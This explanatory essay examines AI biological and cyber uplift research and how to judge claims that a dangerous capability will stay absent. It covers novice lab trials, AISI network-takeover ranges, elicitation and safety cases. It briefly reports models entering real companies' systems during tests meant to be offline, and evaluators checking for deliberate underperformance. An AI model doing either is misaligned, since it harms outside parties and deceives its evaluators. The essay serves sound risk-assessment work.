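Written instructions don't supply missing laboratory skill, because they leave out much of what their writers know. In one much-discussed virus study, a large team spent ten years preparing and four years on the research, then published an eight-page article.

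The missing know-how passes between people mainly when they work side by side. People could explain some of it if they noticed that it needed explaining, but some rests on habits they don't know they have. In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a team can have know-how that no single member has, and that this knowledge tends to be lost when the team splits up. Her best example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received extensive instructions and samples but still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after some of the designers came to work with them, and even then they spent three more years adapting the process to the site.

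The last premise is that the groups most likely to want such weapons are bad at building up this know-how. Secrecy keeps their people apart, and leaders choose staff for loyalty. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists, and Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work for security reasons.

If all four premises hold, a language model mostly gives such groups more written instructions, which they could already get. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a novice couldn't tell when a model's advice was wrong.

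The history is strong evidence that instructions and money are not enough, but weaker evidence that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. These programmes also suffered from fear and bad management, and five cases are too few to separate the causes. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, who reviewed the book, objects that it never defines success. In 1979 an accidental leak from a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet the book dates large-scale testing of that weapon to the late 1980s. An army wants a weapon with predictable effects that spares its own troops, but a terrorist may not care about either. The five programmes also had no adviser that could answer questions at any hour.

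### Can the knowledge be put into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that companies are wrong to treat tacit knowledge as a safeguard in their safety assessments. They divide a technical project into "elements of success" and argue that a model can describe each of them in words. The data scientist Stephen Turner writes in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) that Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily articulate it, so it stops being tacit once somebody has put it into words.

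Their conclusion depends partly on that definition. Polanyi put into words the rule cyclists follow to keep their balance, but reading it doesn't enable anyone to ride a bicycle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit but says that analysts who reduce all of it to tips of this kind define it too narrowly.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training, learned from material he found online, and solved problems his sources didn't cover. They think his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without a teacher. But they picked it because he succeeded, and it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. Chemicals are also more predictable than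 organisms, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument began with that difference.

They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and reported that all three gave accurate guidance. One of these, Llama 3.1 405B, is a text-only model, so text was enough for the guidance. But the evidence consists only of the conversations, so it doesn't show whether a beginner could have carried out the work.

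"Tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, so lab inexperience is a poor defence. They note that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter a competition to engineer biological systems. However, those students usually have teachers and teammates, and the learning times are experienced scientists' estimates, not measurements.

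### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got about 22% of the questions right in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 got about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. The claim that a system without laboratory experience can't answer such questions is "overtaken" rather than "refuted", because o3 also trained on images and many of the questions include pictures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, gives results only for the text questions because 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the test need images.

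The VCT leaves out openly hazardous material, and the Beam report describes it as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Good answers may also not be enough for a novice to succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice in a laboratory must first notice that something has gone wrong, then describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and then judge whether the answer is right.

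Tests in which novices use models on a computer come a little closer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also tried. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), puts the accuracy of the novices with models at 4.16 times that of the internet group. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

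Models are weaker at deciding what to do next in a real project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 past laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

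### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from testing inexperienced people in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which staff who had never done such work attempted a standard exercise with bacteria. Some had a reasoning model, and others had only the internet. The pilot had at most ten participants, so it could show that such a study was possible but was too small to measure much.

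Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together served as a proxy for the skills needed to produce a virus. Staff taught them safety but no techniques, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

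The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as the researchers assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three core tasks, as forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three core tasks, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (one of the three), result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

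Only four people with models and five without completed all three tasks, so the difference between the groups isn't meaningful. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. So models may have raised the chance of success somewhat or slightly lowered it, but they probably didn't triple it. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks before they stopped. The pooled analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

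The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices with only the internet and no models managed it. Both this group and the group with models named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This suggests that people pick up some of these skills by watching a demonstration, even a recorded one. At least for basic techniques, that counts against the premise that know-how passes only between people who work together.

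### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The tacit-knowledge argument predicts a result this weak, but bad advice from the models would also produce one. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out which had happened. They looked at a task in which people first chose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then did the handwork.

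In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. About four in five therefore failed, but not necessarily at the bench, because many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the handwork was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

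Much of the failure therefore came in reading and reasoning, before anyone needed hands-on skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was right that novices would not catch a model's errors, but that barrier gets lower as models make fewer of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed anyway. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case the 41% success rate is too high for a typical novice.

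The claim that a language model can't much help a novice through a demanding series of laboratory tasks is "standing", based on evidence from models that are now more than a year old. The explanation that the necessary skill is tacit is "disputed". The trial provides little evidence about people with some training, who can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, and who already have some of the manual skill that novices lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may gain more from a model than novices do, and the tacit-knowledge argument is least reassuring about them. The trial also didn't test a whole project, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate.

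The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also said they would associate a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### How companies assess the risk

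AI companies have not assumed that a lack of laboratory skill will stop people from making biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. Both decisions came before the results of the Boston trial.

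AI developers' more recent assessments, published in documents called system cards, rely heavily on digital work. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 concentrates on what the model can do by itself rather than with a novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of the tests. In one, the model has to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, which it can't have read about. In another, it has to invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a laboratory workflow it can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms and in simulation. These tests reveal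 more about a model's scientific judgement than a quiz would, but a simulated experiment can't go wrong in all the ways a real one can.

### Three ways round the barrier

A model could explain the skill in words well enough for a person to learn it through practice. Only this route depends on what a model can learn from text, and it is the route the Boston trial mostly tested.

A model could also watch somebody work and correct mistakes as they happen, as a supervisor does. In the trial, 60% of the participants with access to models uploaded pictures, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But a photograph sent after something has gone wrong is a poor substitute for a supervisor in the room, and the models of 2025 may have misread the pictures. Developers are working on that weakness. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*,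 published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that involve raw data and ambiguous images. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and describes where models still fall short. Even if the tacit-knowledge argument is right that text can't teach laboratory skill, that limit might give no protection if live correction works.

A would-be attacker might also never acquire the skill, because other people or machines do the work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully carried out a routine piece of DNA work. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared and refilled its supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted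 some of the results. It also worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with living cells. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise finds that automated laboratories work within narrow limits, and cites a microscopy study in which models that answered questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

When a laboratory is automated, the people who build and maintain it need the hands-on skill. Someone who sends it a request may need very little skill, so protection depends less on what that person can do and more on whether the laboratory's operators check who is asking and why.

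## How to judge a claim that a dangerous capability will stay absent

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. One example is the view that language models can't help a novice make a biological weapon, because the work takes hands-on skill. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. In a control argument, the robber is an adult in jail, and the diamond's safety depends on the jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free but honest, and the diamond's safety depends on the robber's character.

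Developers use these arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that AI developers relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they stated them explicitly.

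Important decisions still depend on claims that a dangerous capability will stay absent. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers didn't intend. Their best guess was also that the risk from the July models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

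The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that automate research. It found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Claims that a dangerous capability will stay absent get weaker as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Clymer and colleagues agree, reasoning that a system that could do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

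### Five premises

Let K stand for the ingredient that models supposedly lack, such as laboratory skill. The argument then has five premises:

1. The harm requires K.
2. Models lack K.
3. No other training, tool or person will supply K.
4. If models had K, tests would have shown it.
5. All of this will stay true for the period that matters.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five are true. In practice the premises overlap, because the tests in the fourth are usually the evidence for the second, but the argument is still less certain than it might seem from its weakest premise alone.

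### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

Before April 2026, no model had completed it. Models could already solve difficult security puzzles, but each puzzle tests a single skill. A reasonable person could have argued that models lacked the ability to keep a long attack going across many machines. In this example, that ability is K, and the harm is an unaided takeover of a company's network.

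In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first success. By December two OpenAI models had also beaten Zero Energy, a much harder range.

| Range | Model | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
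| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The third and fourth rows come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which reports that the later version of Mythos Preview also took over an industrial control range no model had beaten before.

A test's conditions matter as much as its scores. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network, and its designers planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted way in. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. Neither range had defenders who could respond to an attack. A mistake in setting up Zero Energy also gave the models more initial access than the testers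 intended.

### Does the harm require the missing ingredient?

Critics of language models have sometimes said that an ability requires something that turned out to be unnecessary. Bender and Koller regarded arithmetic as outside language, but GPT-3 learned addition from text. Someone who claims that a harm requires a particular ingredient should therefore show that people who had everything else have failed, and look hard for anyone who succeeded without it.

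Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest route to serious harm, because a system that can't manage that route is unlikely to manage a harder one. They describe a route by its attacker, method and target. For example, a person with technical knowledge but no security training might use a model to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software.

In the network example, a model almost by definition must be able to sustain a long attack to take over the network unaided. But a criminal could run the attack personally and give the model one problem at a time. Models had begun to solve expert-level security puzzles in 2025, so even before April 2026 the argument gave little reason to feel safe from a skilled criminal with an AI assistant.

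### Do models lack it?

People still cite reports of models' failures after those reports are out of date, as Bowman found with the 2017 study of reading comprehension. A claim that a dangerous capability will stay absent therefore needs support from a recent test of the strongest model, released or not.

A claim like this should also show how close the model came to succeeding. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task to find the "margin of safety". GPT-2 had a very large margin because it would have failed at almost any version of the task. Opus 4.6 had a small margin because, although it never completed The Last Ones, it got through 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

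A pass-or-fail score can hide steady progress. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete about 3% of its attacks. At 99% per step, it will complete about 72%. Tests could therefore show almost no successes for years and then a sudden jump, even though the model had been improving steadily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its analysis.

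### Could something else supply it?

AI systems have gained several abilities that language models lacked, through outside tools or other kinds of training. With a classical planner, GPT-5.4 solved delivery problems that it had mostly failed alone, and a machine learned to load a dishwasher from robot data. So even a correct argument that text can't teach an ability doesn't show that AI systems will continue to lack it.

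Testers should give the model the tools, extra training and human help that a plausible attacker could get. Goemans and colleagues describe two complementary kinds of test. In one, people with limited skills attempt a task with the model's help. In the other, the model works as an agent with tools, because a skilled attacker could build such an agent, and the agent might do better than a person typing questions.

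AISI's testers supplied the network access themselves, and AISI limited its April conclusion to networks that an attacker has already entered. That limit is only modestly reassuring, because a person can supply the access with a stolen password.

Zero Energy also showed that a model can build some of the tools it lacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Anyone who claims that a capability will stay absent because the model lacks a tool should explain why the model couldn't write that tool itself.

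### What does a failed test rule out?

A failed test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard to bring that ability out, which is called elicitation. For example, a tester who never let GPT-5 write out its working would have concluded that it could barely do long multiplication.

Clymer and colleagues prefer to train the model on records of people performing the task, then test it again. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task the way those people did, though it might be able to do it another way. It might also have failed because the training used too few examples or went wrong.

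For tests that concern sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues say testers should try different prompts, tools and further training until failures with trivial causes stop appearing and extra effort brings little improvement. Even this much effort may not match what a government could do with a private collection of software flaws, so the researchers recommend acting well before a score reaches a dangerous level.

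A failed test shows only what a model didn't do with the effort the testers spent. In AISI's April test, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. Its seven failures therefore don't show what it would have done with a billion. A determined attacker may be able to spend more than the testers did, and by December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost only $168.

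The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking in each time it tries. It will fail ten tests in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who can make 60 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. (On a real network, failed attempts might alert somebody, so the attacker might not get that many.)

Models might also underperform on purpose, so evaluators look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. METR did this with GPT-5 and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

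Incidents outside these tests can reveal abilities that a failed test missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some other tests with internet access, and staff later found a fourth case among those tests, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That version had gained access to a real system months before AISI reported that Opus 4.6 couldn't finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack. The two results are compatible, because entering one system is much easier than taking over a whole network. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the AISI result that Opus 4.6 couldn't break into any real system.

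Tests can also become too easy to show what a model can't do. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because that would have required more hard tasks. Evaluators then have to rely on other evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim.

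By September, METR was basing its assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, primarily on past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. This is probably better evidence than a test that has become too easy for the model, but outsiders can't easily check it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

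The best evidence for this premise is a test that the strongest model still fails after thorough elicitation, along with a record of the effort spent on that elicitation. An independent party should choose the tasks or at least review them, since Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that a model does badly on.

### How long will the claim hold?

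AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and both Astra models beat it the first time they were tested. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but a claim based on those failures would not have predicted the Astra results.

Past trends may also underestimate how soon a capability will appear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If progress is twice as fast, a safety margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace will last about six months.

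A claim that a capability will stay absent should come with an expiry date and a list of events that would trigger a new test sooner, such as a more capable model or a better way of connecting models to tools. The date depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights it has published, so a claim about a model with published weights has to allow for every tool and training method that people might add later.

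The developer also needs to know what will protect people when the inability argument fails. For Astra, OpenAI now relies partly on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users, which may catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. The safety of the public version depends on how well these measures work together. The argument that they make it safe is a control argument and needs its own evidence.

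### How sure is sure enough?

The standard of proof should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that a claim of inability is wrong, L the average loss if it is wrong, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent the loss. On average, the precaution pays for itself when

pL > C

As an invented example, suppose a claim is 90% likely to be right, a mistake would cost $10 billion, and a precaution that would prevent the whole loss costs $200 million. The expected loss without the precaution is 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion, which is five times the cost of the precaution. The claim is probably true but still too weak to justify skipping the precaution. For that, the chance of a mistake would have to fall to 2% ($200 million divided by $10 billion), so the claim would have to be 98% likely to be right. If the precaution prevented only half the loss, 96% would be enough.

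A failed test can raise confidence from 90% to 98%, but only if the elicitation is good. Suppose that a model without the ability always fails the test, and that a model with the ability fails it with probability m because the testers didn't bring the ability out. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

This is 2% or less only if m is at most about 0.18, which means the test has to detect the ability at least 82% of the time. Someone who starts from even odds, which is closer to the record of past claims, needs a test that detects it about 98% of the time. Few evaluators could honestly promise that rate for a new kind of attack.

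Averages are also a poor guide to disasters that nobody could recover from. Clymer and colleagues recommend accepting lower probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do, and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit for catastrophe. A claim that is 90% likely to be right would leave a 10% risk, which is 100 times that limit.

### The cost of false alarms

The same formula can show that a precaution isn't worth taking. If p in the example were 1% instead of 10%, the expected loss would be $100 million and the precaution would cost twice as much as it saved. Exaggerating p to be on the safe side is therefore a mistake.

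The poor record of people who said "never" is not evidence that any particular danger is near. GPT-3's success at addition refuted an argument about form, but it doesn't show whether a novice with a chatbot can grow a virus, and the Boston trial found no clear benefit from models. The record is also little help in predicting when a claim will fail. If a claim has an even chance of failing within ten years, and the risk is the same every year, its chance of failing in any one year is less than 7%.

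People can also read too much into a model's successes. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and AISI has not yet shown that a model can take over a network while a security team is trying to stop it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large increase in one generation, but Astra still failed most of the challenges.

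Precautions can do harm too. AISI points out that the skills attackers need can also help defenders, so a safeguard that stops a model from looking for software flaws will sometimes hinder people trying to fix them. Delays are also expensive. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August, after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. AISI's results in December suggest that the concern was justified, but OpenAI had to decide without them. If companies often paused for dangers that never appeared, they would probably become less willing to pause for a real one.

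Having someone argue the other side can limit both kinds of mistake. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts present a "risk case" whenever a developer presents a safety case, so that regulators can weigh the two as a court would. The experts would have to show that a specific route to harm is plausible, which is harder than pointing out that sceptics have been wrong before.

### Questions to ask

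- What exactly can't the system do, and what result would prove the claim wrong?
- Has anyone caused this kind of harm without the missing ingredient?
- Which model did the testers use, how recently, and how close did it come?
- Could a tool, further training or another person supply what the model lacks?
- How much effort did the testers spend, and was the model still improving when they stopped?
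- When does the claim expire, and what will protect people if it fails sooner?
- How much would a mistake cost, how much would the precaution cost, and is the claim certain enough given both?
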